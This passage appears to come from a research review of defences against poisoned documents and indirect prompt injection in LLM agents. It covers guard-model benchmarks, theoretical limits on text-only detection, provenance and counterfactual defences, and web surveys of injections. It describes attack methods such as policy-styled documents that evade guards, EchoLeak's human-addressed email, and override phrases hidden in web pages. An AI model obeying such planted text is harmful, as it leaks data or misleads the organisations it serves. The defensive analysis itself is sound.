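| ProtectAI v2 | 13 of 133 | 15 of 110 |
| WildGuard | 2 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |
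| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0 of 133 | 0 of 110 |

This is far stronger evidence for retraining than the PIGuard result. A small model trained on the right kind of text caught nearly all the attacks, almost none of which the existing guards had caught. But the test included only 110 harmless responses, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 3%.

The same two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, wrote the attacks for training and for this test. Detection fell to 85.5% for attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% for those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Dingeto and Leeney also trained three versions of the guard, each without one type of attack, and tested each version on the type it had not seen. They caught 87.0% of attacks that put a link in the agent's reply, 88.6% of those that altered what the agent wrote and 81.7% of those that redirected the agent. The guard caught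 88.2% of attacks that entered through one service and aimed at another, and flagged none of 192 harmless responses in the same test.

So the gain extends to new services, writers and types of attack within this benchmark, but much of it may come from surface features the attacks share. Dingeto and Leeney chose a small classifier because the attacks often contain similar markers, such as audit notes, compliance footers and web links in a particular format. Leaving out one type of attack doesn't remove those markers from the training data, because the other types have them too.

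The harmless responses, by contrast, came from runs without such footers. Real business records contain many genuine audit notes and compliance notices, and a guard that had learned to treat them as signs of attack would still raise no false alarms on these 110 responses. Li and Liu's trigger-word sentences revealed the equivalent bias in injection detectors, but AgentRedGuard's test includes nothing comparable.

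Dingeto and Leeney did catch two other shortcuts during development. At first, they labelled every response from a compromised service as an attack, including bare confirmations and error messages that carried nothing from the attacker. The classifier learned to flag the shape of those responses. They corrected this by counting a response as an attack only if it carried the injected content and was at least 120 characters long. (Length may have become a minor cue as a result, since many harmless examples are shorter.)

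The second shortcut appeared when Dingeto and Leeney gave the classifier the user's request along with the response. This version detected every attack in the held-out test with no false alarms. They then swapped the requests, pairing harmless responses with requests from attack scenarios and attacks with requests from harmless ones. The classifier flagged 80% of the harmless responses and only 60% of the attacks. It had learned which part of the corpus a request came from. When they added swapped pairs to the training data, the classifier stopped using the request altogether.

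## Can any classifier catch such a document from its text alone?

Retraining improved some detectors, so the originals had missed useful information in the text. But the text may not always contain enough information to identify an attack. For example, a company's document store might contain a sentence telling staff to put the customer number in every quarterly report. The compliance department may have written it so that auditors can trace each figure to an account, or an outsider may have uploaded it to make the company break privacy law. A classifier that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in either case, so it can't flag the attack without also flagging the legitimate instruction.

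The correct label depends on who added the document and what the organisation's rules are. A text-only classifier can still beat guessing if planted documents tend to differ from genuine ones, such as in vocabulary or length. The size of that difference limits how well the classifier can do.

### A ceiling on detection

Let $P$ be the distribution of poisoned documents and $Q$ the distribution of genuine ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts $A$:

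$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The texts that a classifier flags form one such set. Its detection rate is $P(A)$ and its false-positive rate is $Q(A)$, so

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-positive rate}\le\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), Sadasivan and colleagues used this inequality in 2023 to derive a limit on what any detector of machine-written text can achieve. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to programs that monitor AI agents.

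Here is an invented example in which the text reveals only which of three kinds a document belongs to:

| Kind of document | Share of poisoned documents | Share of genuine policies |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't ask for an identifier | 50% | 70% |
| Asks for an identifier | 30% | 25% |
| Asks for an identifier and justifies it at length | 20% | 5% |

The distance is $\tfrac12(0.20+0.05+0.15)=0.20$. A classifier that flags the last two kinds catches 50% of the poisoned documents and 30% of the genuine ones. That 20-point gap is the maximum possible, but most operators couldn't tolerate so many false alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best classifier flags one in five documents of the last kind and catches 4% of all poisoned documents. The bound allows 21%, so the real limit at a strict threshold can be much lower.

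The same distance also limits average accuracy. If half the documents are poisoned, the lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac12(1-\text{TV})$, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains. That is 40% in this example and 50%, no better than guessing, when the distance is zero.

The inequality also means that the gap between any detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate is a minimum for the distance, apart from sampling error. The retrained PIGuard had a gap of about 41 points on Dash and colleagues' legitimate-looking memory attacks, so the distance in that benchmark is probably at least 0.4. AprielGuard's zero flags out of seventy can't be used to estimate the distance, because a guard that never flags anything has a gap of zero even if the two kinds of text are completely different. WildGuard's flags at upload can't be used either without its verdicts on genuine policies.

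In the bound, $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over everything the classifier receives. If it receives the uploader's identity or the company's rulebook along with the text, both distributions include that information, and the distance between them can grow.

### False facts in an agent's memory

The clearest example of the limits of classifying from text alone is a false statement that sounds ordinary. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted such statements in an agent's memory using LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it, such as a claim that a user had 15 playlists when the true number was 20. The 360 false memories contained no instructions and made up 1.2% of the store, but they reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

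Karunanidhi's memory system screens each text before storing it. It checks the format, searches for passwords and personal data, applies rules for spotting injections and, in some cases, asks a language model. The full system did well on ordinary injections:

| Texts | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections from InjecAgent | 250 | 83.2% flagged |
| Direct injections | 263 | 74.1% flagged |
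| Li and Liu's harmless trigger-word sentences | 339 | 3.5% flagged |
| Ordinary chat exchanges | 124,462 | 0.09% refused |
| False memories | 360 | None refused |

(The abstract gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on the trigger-word sentences, but that figure belongs to a version without the language model.)

The system refused false memories slightly less often than ordinary ones. At 95% confidence, its true refusal rate for false memories is at most about 1%, or 3% if we count the three exchanges about each question as one observation. The first three rows count flags, which are easier to trigger than refusals because a flag from the language model blocks a text only when the model is at least 80% confident. The result on InjecAgent is strong largely because of the password search, which reacted to strings that looked like credentials and produced about three quarters of the detections.

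Karunanidhi argues that a better text-only detector wouldn't help, because it would need the right answer to recognise a wrong one. That is convincing for any single statement. But the 360 statements together may still differ in style from ordinary chat, since one model wrote them all. A classifier trained on them could learn that model's habits instead of how to detect falsehood, and so could fail on false statements by anyone else.

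Access to the existing memories would help only partly. A screener could detect that 15 playlists conflicts with 20, but it could not determine which number is right. People's circumstances change, and LongMemEval includes questions where a later statement correctly replaces an earlier one.

### Is it "structurally impossible" to detect policy-styled documents?

Ahad and colleagues similarly call it "structurally impossible" to detect their seventy documents from content, because the documents are legitimate policy. To support this, they would have to show that the distance between the planted documents and genuine policies is close to zero, but they didn't measure that distance.

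Their paper does contain an impossibility theorem, but it addresses a different question, whether an agent's session logs can show that a planted document is at fault rather than the model. The proof replaces the planted document with harmless filler and treats the logs from the two cases as indistinguishable, partly because the guards pass both texts. But the paper defines the logs to include the retrieved text, so anyone who could recognise the planted document from its text could tell the logs apart. The proof therefore assumes that nobody can recognise the document this way.

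Unlike a false fact such as a wrong number of playlists, a policy-styled document that orders staff to put patient numbers in a report conflicts with a rule, the privacy rule that Ahad and colleagues use to define harm. A reader who knew that rule could spot the conflict in the sixty documents that name the identifier. The other ten are harder because they omit it, but gpt-oss-20b worked out the missing identifier from five of them, so a screening model might do so too. Ahad and colleagues report no test in which a model judged the documents after being given the rule.

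A conflict with an existing rule doesn't prove a document is malicious, because genuine amendments also contradict the rules they replace. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, planted three fake amendment notices in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the original. Many also gave the correct original value, so an automatic scorer marked them as correct.

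### Detectors that compare documents with one another

A-MemGuard, the memory defence that Ahad and colleagues tested, compares records rather than looking for attack phrases. *MemForm* (2026) describes it as working out what an agent would conclude from each retrieved record, then looking for records whose reasoning departs from the consensus. It flagged 50% of the planted documents and 80% of the genuine ones, a gap of $-30$ points, so it did worse than random guessing in this sample. With only 24 documents, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (Fisher's $p\approx0.21$).

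This result doesn't support the claim that detection is impossible either. If A-MemGuard really did flag genuine documents more often, an operator could reverse its verdicts and catch half of the planted documents with 20% false alarms. The result does show that this defence would be useless in a store of company rules.

Ahad and colleagues blame A-MemGuard's validators, which they describe as calibrated for openly hostile wording. Another possible explanation is that each genuine rule looks like an outlier because rules on different subjects lead to different conclusions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard also fails when there are enough forged records to form the consensus.

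In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) were able to distinguish planted rules from genuine ones by their text. They simulated drones and ground vehicles guarding several gates under 60 written rules, 20 each on workflow, engagement and capabilities. They also wrote 24 poisoned rules that sent every vehicle to one gate. A single poisoned rule appeared among the three rules retrieved for 17 of 20 commands.

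Their detector embeds each rule and measures its distance from the nearest rule in each of the three categories. The spread is the largest of these distances minus the smallest. A rule at distances of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35 has a spread of 0.30, which suggests it belongs to the first category. A rule at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 has a spread of 0.10 and doesn't clearly fit any category. Every genuine rule had a spread above 0.20, and every poisoned rule had one below 0.15. With a threshold of 0.17 and a second anomaly detector, the system flagged all 24 poisoned rules and none of the 60 genuine ones.

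This perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks. Solanki and colleagues filled the poisoned rules with vocabulary from all three categories so that any command would retrieve them, and their detector measures this property. They also chose the threshold after seeing the gap. The genuine rules may also have had an advantage, because each was in the reference set and the researchers mention no step to stop a rule from counting as its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. A new genuine rule wouldn't have this advantage.

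Fluent planted text written for other purposes is harder to separate from genuine text. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) found that false evidence written by a language model shares the vocabulary and style of genuine evidence. Neither the predictability of the wording nor clustering by vocabulary reliably separated the two.

### Measuring how widely a document is retrieved

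Ahad and colleagues propose three defences of their own. One of them, Retrieval Concentration Monitoring, uses much the same signal as Solanki and colleagues' detector. A planted document has to reach all three agents to do its full harm, so it must be relevant to three different queries. Ahad and colleagues expect a genuine policy to be relevant to one at most. For a set of queries $Q$, they score document $m$ as

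$$\text{WRC}(m)=\frac{1}{|Q|(|Q|-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}d(q_i,q_j)\,\mathbf 1[m\text{ retrieved for both }q_i\text{ and }q_j]$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two queries. A document that the database returns for no more than one query scores zero.

All 18 poisoned documents in the test scored 1.485 or more, and all eight benign ones scored zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that detection from content is impossible. Ahad and colleagues correctly point out that the monitor doesn't evaluate what a document says, but its score depends only on the text of the document, the agents' queries and the other documents in the store. It needs no record of who uploaded anything.

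The test is too small to show that the monitor works in general. Ahad and colleagues set the threshold at 1.4848, just below the lowest poisoned score in the same data. With eight benign documents and no false alarms, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 32%. The benign documents may also have been easy to classify. Three queries with three results each can retrieve at most nine of the 90 genuine documents, so most would score zero because no query retrieves them. A better control would be a genuine company-wide policy that applies to all three agents.

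There is also a problem with the scores themselves. For three queries with normalised embeddings $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$0\le\lVert a+b+c\rVert^2=3+2(a\cdot b+a\cdot c+b\cdot c)$$

so the three similarities add up to at least $-1.5$ and their average is at least $-0.5$. The average distance, which is the highest score a document can get, is therefore at most 1.5. Ahad and colleagues report 1.544 for the financial documents, so they must have used a different formula from the one they print.

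The threshold also seems too high to catch some of their own documents. Of the 37 that the appendix lists individually, 13 were retrieved for only two queries and still increased violations. Under the printed formula, such a document can't score above 0.67. A lower threshold would catch it, provided genuine documents do score close to zero.

Ahad and colleagues argue that attackers can't evade the monitor without weakening the attack. They rewrote each of five documents in five ways to narrow its scope. In 11 of the 25 versions, the score fell below the threshold and the attack stopped working. No version scored below the threshold while keeping its full effect. But the 13 documents show that a narrower document can still do some harm, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that several narrow documents together could evade the monitor.

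### Removing a document to see whether the harm stops

A second defence, Counterfactual Composition Testing, looks for the document that caused a violation after it has happened. It runs the agents three times to confirm the violation by majority vote. It then removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and repeats the three runs. If the violation persists, it puts the document back and tries the next. The first document whose removal stops the violation is the suspected cause.

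This shows what the agents do without the document, which cannot be learned from reading it. It also requires someone to recognise the violation in the reports, so the operator still needs to know the rule.

The test identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 benign ones. The 95% interval for the detection rate, 69% to 96%, is optimistic because the cases reuse eight documents. The lack of false alarms is partly due to the procedure's design, since it stops without naming a document if it finds no violation to explain. In the three failures, gpt-oss-20b kept producing patient identifiers after the document was removed, apparently because it picked them up from medical vocabulary in the stored reports.

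These figures come from the last of six runs. Between runs, Ahad and colleagues changed the number of repetitions for some models and replaced one document. Detection over all 25 attack cases ranged from 76% to 84%, with at most one false alarm per run. Ahad and colleagues describe the sixth run as the first to meet all their criteria, but the second run had the same detection rate, and its single false alarm was within their limit. The range over all six runs is a fairer summary than the last result alone.

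The main practical obstacle is the number of runs required. A store of 91 documents could require 276 runs of the whole pipeline if the document that caused the violation were tested last. If two planted documents were each enough to cause the violation, it would still occur after either one was removed.

Testing only the documents the agent has just retrieved takes less computation, but it still requires one replay for each. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) run these replays in advance and train a model to predict their outcome from the task, the agent's history and the memories. They give the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks routine and supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second prevents the theft. Pan and colleagues conclude that text features alone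 can't reliably identify the memory responsible.

### Recording where a document came from

The third defence of Ahad and colleagues, Memory-Persistent Information-Flow Control, restores some of the missing provenance. When someone outside the organisation uploads a document, the software stores an "external" label with it. When an agent later retrieves the document, a text filter deletes phrases that tell the reader to include a data field. The label must outlast the session. An earlier system, FIDES, kept its labels only during a session and blocked just 9 of 110 attacks in the following one.

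The new defence blocked 107 of the same 110 attacks (97%). A separate set of 55 demonstrations gives a less favourable picture. The defence blocked all 24 financial attacks, but its results on health records depended on the model behind the agents:

| Agent model | Attacks on health records blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 8 |

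Ahad and colleagues say that the defence blocked at least 90% of attacks for every model in the larger test, but they don't reconcile that figure with this table. The label survived in all 55 demonstrations, so the weakness arises after the software reads it. Ahad and colleagues suggest that larger models infer the identifiers from medical vocabulary even after the filter has removed the instruction. But size can't explain the result for Mistral-7B, which is no larger than the two models that did well.

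The filter also edits genuine documents that come from outside. Ahad and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about zero but don't say how many genuine documents they tested.

A label can also disappear when an agent summarises an external document and saves the summary as its own note. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that the summary is authentic, and that nobody can tell it from a harmless one without its history. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) therefore proposes that anything an agent derives from untrusted text should remain untrusted.

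Even an accurate label doesn't say whether a document is true. Karunanidhi's system ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question and trust in the source. At the original weights, a trusted memory could stay ahead of an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's similarity was less than 0.175 higher. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the trust term did almost nothing, and accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it. A higher trust weight raised the margin to 0.544, with very different effects in three kinds of store:

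| Contents of the store | Accuracy without trust weighting | Accuracy with the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories are the only untrusted texts | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False memories among mostly harmless untrusted texts | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false memories, but the correct evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the last case, the system excluded every piece of correct evidence because it came through an untrusted channel. The 70% also somewhat overstates the system's performance, because the weighting removed irrelevant texts along with the false ones. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this.

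He's study of building rules offers an independent comparison between provenance and checks on content. One defence admitted only passages from a list of approved documents. Another compared the system's stored facts with a hand-made table of the real rules, and a third checked whether the cited text supported each answer. He ran each defence three times on 72 questions under attack and 78 clean ones:

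| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked questions answered correctly | Attacked questions refused | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| List of approved documents | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Comparison with the real rules | 16.7% | 44.9% | 0% | 87.2% |
| Check against cited text | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |

Only the list of approved documents reduced attacks while keeping the system useful. The comparison with the real rules had no measurable effect, which weakens the case for a screener that knows the rules. However, He's table covered only about half the questions, and the attack made false claims about when a rule applied instead of changing a number that could be checked against the table. A language model with the full rulebook might do better.

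If the list worked fully, it would also exclude genuine amendments that nobody has approved yet. He tested this with a real amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 17 correctly when the amendment was in the store but not on the list, 16 when it was on the list, and 3 when it was absent. The unlisted amendment got through because the system had also turned each document into short descriptions of things and their relationships, which carried no provenance and bypassed the list. The few attacks that still succeeded seem to have used the same route. He recommends checking documents before the system processes them.

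*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on provenance, but uses it to control actions. It uses the user's request to decide which sources may supply sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, and blocks any action that takes such a value from another source, however the attacker words the text. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6% to 0.3%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE covers only harm done through tools, so it wouldn't have stopped the agents in Ahad and colleagues' experiment from writing patient numbers into their reports.

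## What do poisoned documents found in real use look like?

Restricting an agent to trusted sources excludes some useful text, and whether the restriction is worthwhile depends partly on what attackers plant. Surveys of the public web mostly find open commands, which are also mostly what they search for.

### Fifteen thousand injections on the public web

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a classifier on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They collected known attack phrases from research papers and incident reports, then swapped in alternative verbs and nouns until they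 had 3,963 phrases. They also searched for such phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

The searches produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers separated instructions aimed at an AI from tutorials, code samples and news about prompt injection, often judging groups of similar matches together. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl, only 43% of the matches were real injections, and about eight pages in a million contained one.

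Nearly all the injections found in real use (15,309, or 99.5%) were blunt attempts to override the model's earlier instructions. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of the injections. About 19% used urgency or a claim of authority, usually to reinforce an override.

The aims were less uniform, and some injections had more than one:

| Aim | Injections | Share of all injections | Hosts |
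|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Stop an AI from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Site operators themselves placed 78% of the injections, often to fend off programs that copy their pages, so many of the people responsible were hardly attackers. The host counts depend heavily on a few deployments, with a single template accounting for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts.

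Most of the injections would have done little. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four page formats, and the models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs.

At least 87% of the injections were hidden from human visitors, either in parts of a page that browsers don't display or in text too small or faint to read. A policy-styled document, by contrast, has to look normal to anyone who opens it.

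### Do other surveys agree?

Google also searched Common Crawl in 2026 and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI visitors. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then had people check the results. The few attempts at data theft were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying counts.

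The security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect these attacks, classifies 37.8% of the injections found in its own monitoring as visible plain text, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible ones, under 2% of their collection. The two figures can't be reconciled because the company doesn't give its sample size or explain how it selected the pages.

Palo Alto Networks classifies 85.2% of the injections as social engineering, but that category is too broad to show that the text resembles policy. It includes a hidden order to ignore all instructions and print one word five million times.

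One case in the same report does borrow a company's authority. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks found a scam advert with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review adverts. The text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advert and told the system to replace its old instructions. The page repeated the attempt 24 times, disguised in different ways. A document written as policy might make a similar false claim of approval, but this page also contained many explicit commands that a detector could find. Palo Alto Networks knows of no deployed review system that such an attack has fooled.

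### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026), cited by Ahad and colleagues, identified 31 companies in 14 industries trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Its researchers found 50 distinct prompts in links that passed through email over 60 days. The links were usually behind a button offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

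This is memory poisoning in real use, but it differs considerably from the attack in *The Misattribution Gap*. The text arrived as the user's own message rather than as a stored document, and every prompt included an explicit command to remember something or apply it in future conversations. The companies were ordinary businesses that wanted recommendations. Microsoft says success varied between assistants and over time but gives no rate.

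Once the attack works, the saved text may also be worded differently from the original request. Microsoft shows an assistant's saved memories listing a website as a trusted source. The original request contains a command for a guard to detect, but the saved memory may contain only a favourable statement about a company. Screening the memory is much closer to spotting a false fact, which Karunanidhi's memory system failed to do.

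### Text that addresses a person or describes a procedure

The clearest evidence that a deployed guard can miss such wording comes from security researchers rather than criminals. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's email and company files. An email from outside the company could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft used a classifier to block injections. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the email got past the classifier because its instructions seemed to be written for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

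*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that the classifier would have flagged an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, whereas the successful email got past it. This resembles the contrast in classifier inversion, but the paper reports no test of the explicit order and no detection rate for either kind of message. The successful email also contained requests, though they were addressed to a person, so it falls somewhere between an ordinary injection and a policy-styled document.

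Researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak as a demonstration and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. The attack shows that the wording can work against a real product, but not how often attackers use it. Ravia, whose company sells a competing kind of protection, blames the miss partly on a shortage of realistic training data and calls detection of such an email "inherently difficult", though not impossible.

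Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes criminals using a similar method on a scam website that posed as software documentation. The site used hidden text and metadata to tell coding agents that they needed a three-dollar licence key to clear an error, and presented the payment as a routine step. Genuine documentation also includes requests for licence payments, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the request is fraudulent. But the text was hidden from human visitors, which gives a detector a clue that a policy-styled document wouldn't provide.

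Zscaler, another security vendor, tested the site on an agent with no spending limit, using 26 models in turn. The agent made the payment with four of them. Zscaler didn't test any guard models. The cryptocurrency account on the site had received payments, but they were larger than the scam requested, so there is no evidence that an agent outside the test ever paid.

Zscaler lists other sites linked to the same operator. One of them, a fake running-shoe shop, also appears in Palo Alto Networks' report, where its hidden text includes a notice of a critical system override. The operator apparently used both a blunt command and a plausible procedure.

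More such attacks may follow, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. But of these cases, the fake documentation most resembles a policy document, and it targeted agents that came across it on the open web rather than a company's own store of rules.

### Why a search for known phrases misses policy-styled documents

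Khodayari and colleagues conclude that attackers replace a model's instructions outright instead of using subtle persuasion, and suggest that defenders deal with override patterns first. That advice is sensible for the injections they collected, but override phrases were a large part of their search list, so the search was likely to return a high share of overrides. They acknowledge that it may miss implicit injections and that nobody knows how many there are.

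Let $\pi$ be the true share of policy-styled documents among all attacks. Suppose a search finds each policy-styled document with probability $s_P$ and each open command with probability $s_C$. The share of policy-styled documents among the attacks it finds is then, on average, about

$$\frac{\pi s_P}{\pi s_P+(1-\pi)s_C}$$

Suppose 1,000 attacks are split evenly between open commands and policy-styled documents, and a search finds 90% of the open commands but only 1% of the policy-styled documents ($s_P = 0.01$). It would find 450 open commands and 5 policy-styled documents, so policy-styled documents would appear to make up 1.1% of attacks when the true figure is 50%. If $s_P$ were zero, their measured share would be zero, however common they were.

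If a search rarely detects policy-styled poisoned documents, finding none is weak evidence that they are rare. The probability of missing all $n$ of them is $(1-s_P)^n$, where $s_P$ is the probability of finding any given one. A search that finds one in a thousand would miss them all 61% of the time if there were 500 and 99.5% of the time if there were five. Someone who initially thought 500 and five equally likely should, after finding none, give five a probability of only 62%. If the search found one in ten, finding none would practically rule out 500.

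The actual value of $s_P$ is unknown, but researchers could measure it by checking the seventy documents from Ahad and colleagues' experiment against the 3,963 phrases. It is probably close to zero, because those documents contain no open commands.

Adding a better classifier after the phrase search doesn't solve this problem. Gemini classified only the pages that had already matched one of Google's phrases, so it couldn't recover the others. The agreement between Google's survey and that of Khodayari and colleagues is also less reassuring than it looks, because both searched the same archive in much the same way. Microsoft advises security teams to look for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted", but those searches would miss a prompt that did the same thing in other words.

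The surveys also covered only public web pages, from Common Crawl. An attacker would add a policy-styled document to a company's internal store, so even a perfect classifier run on every public page would not find it.

Incident reports are also biased, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and traced to a document. One of the tracing methods that Ahad and colleagues tested always identified the model as the cause, so a company that relied on it would have no poisoning incidents to report.

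People would have to check a random sample of documents against the organisation's real rules to get an unbiased estimate. This is impractical on the public web, where even the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found occur on only about one page in 124,000. A company with a few thousand internal documents could have people read them all, although they may also miss a false rule that reads like a real one.

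### How much of this could each benchmark represent?

The evidence gives no share of all real attacks for any style of benchmark. At best, it gives a share of the attacks that one kind of search can find:

| Style of test item | Closest cases in real systems | What is known about its share |
|---|---|---|
| Open commands in retrieved text (BIPIA, InjecAgent, AgentDojo) | 15,309 overrides on the public web | 99.5% of the injections found by phrase search; no figure for all attacks |
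| Open commands to remember something | 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies | No figure |
| Requests worded for a human reader | EchoLeak, a researchers' demonstration | No figure |
| Records with an optimised trigger phrase (AgentPoison) | None in these reports | No figure |
| Policy-styled documents | None in these reports; the false licence procedure is the nearest | No figure |

Even the first row makes the benchmarks look somewhat better than they are. Many of BIPIA's instructions ask only for a harmless change to the answer, much like the injections that try to fill an AI's output with nonsense, which make up 55% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. AgentDojo and InjecAgent concentrate on harmful actions, which are more like attempts to run damaging commands or steal data. Such attempts could do more damage, but they account for only about 1% of the collection.

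PromptArmor's vendor benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, can't fill in the missing figures either, because it measures how often models obey the attacks the company chose to include, not how often real attackers use them. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the detector Dash and colleagues tested. *FrontierBreach* claims that existing benchmarks underrepresent the risks to modern agents because they use simplified tasks and outdated attacks. The company adapted attacks from its own investigations to realistic office work, and reports that they succeeded in 34.9% of tests across 21 models. Individual models' rates ranged from 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, and the later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 2.4%.

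## How should a guard model be tested so that the gap shows?

Nobody knows what share of real attacks read as policy, so no single detection rate can predict how many attacks a guard model will stop. A tester can still measure how well the guard catches each kind of attack among texts like those it will screen. The tester should make choices about the test before seeing the results, because choices made afterward can hide the gap.

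### Choosing the texts and their controls

The tester first specifies what the guard will receive, such as a whole document at upload, a retrieved passage with the agent's query, or a finished report. This matters because the surrounding text can change a detector's verdict. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested ProtectAI v2 on injected instructions with harmless wording. Their average injection score was 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside documents. Length didn't cause the drop, since with 600 characters of surrounding text the instructions scored 0.60 when that text was neutral padding and 0.007 when it was coherent. Testing only the bare instructions would have greatly overstated how well this detector screens documents.

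The test texts for a store of company rules should be complete documents in the formats the company uses. If the guard accepts only 512 tokens, the tester should split each document the way the deployed system does.

Each group of attacks also needs benign controls, harmless texts with the same subject, format and style. The controls for policy-styled documents are genuine policies, including some that tell staff to put customer numbers in a report for a lawful purpose. Without policies like these, a guard could get a perfect score by flagging every document that mentions customer numbers. If a language model wrote the poisoned documents, it should also rewrite the genuine ones, so that the guard can't tell them apart by writing style. Older-style memory attacks need harmless memory records as controls for the same reasons.

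It also helps to write each rule, harmful or legitimate, both as a policy and as a blunt order. A guard that reacts to orders will flag the blunt versions of both kinds of rule, while one that detects harm will flag both versions of the harmful rules and neither version of the legitimate ones. Someone who knows the organisation's real rules has to check which ones are labelled harmful and which legitimate.

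### Keeping training data out of the test

Texts from one source tend to have similar layout and vocabulary, so the test should use sources entirely absent from the guard's training data. The leave-one-dataset-out results in *When Benchmarks Lie* show why this matters for attacks.

It matters for harmless texts too. Shire and Kim, who developed *PIDS-Bench*, trained a DeBERTa classifier to detect injections and found that it raised many false alarms on harmless texts about security. They then added 419 purpose-written harmless texts of this kind to the training data and retrained it:

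| Harmless test texts about security | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written, like the added training texts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| From public collections of chats and instructions | 31.4% | 31.0% |

A tester who used only the purpose-written texts would have concluded that retraining had solved the problem. Adding fewer texts (100, 200 or 300) did not consistently change the results in the second row.

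Paraphrases of training texts can also leak into the test set, so Shire and Kim kept each source text and all its reworded versions in the same data split.

The next step is to search the guard's training data for the test texts. An exact search misses copies with small changes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a broader check, based on runs of eight consecutive tokens. It drops a test prompt if more than half of the prompt's tokens lie in runs that also occur in a single training message, and it uses an exact search for prompts too short for this. If the check drops any prompt built from a jailbreak template, it drops the whole template, which removed 18 of 114 templates. This and the removal of two duplicates cut the test set from 6,532 prompts to 6,290. The check made some mistakes on short prompts, such as matching a harmful prompt to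 a harmless one.

Separate datasets can also overlap. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts in the collection had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of the duplicated texts were harmless, such as stock phrases and email headers.

Many developers don't publish their training data, which makes this audit impossible. The best substitute is to write new test texts after the guard's release, since these can't have been in its training data.

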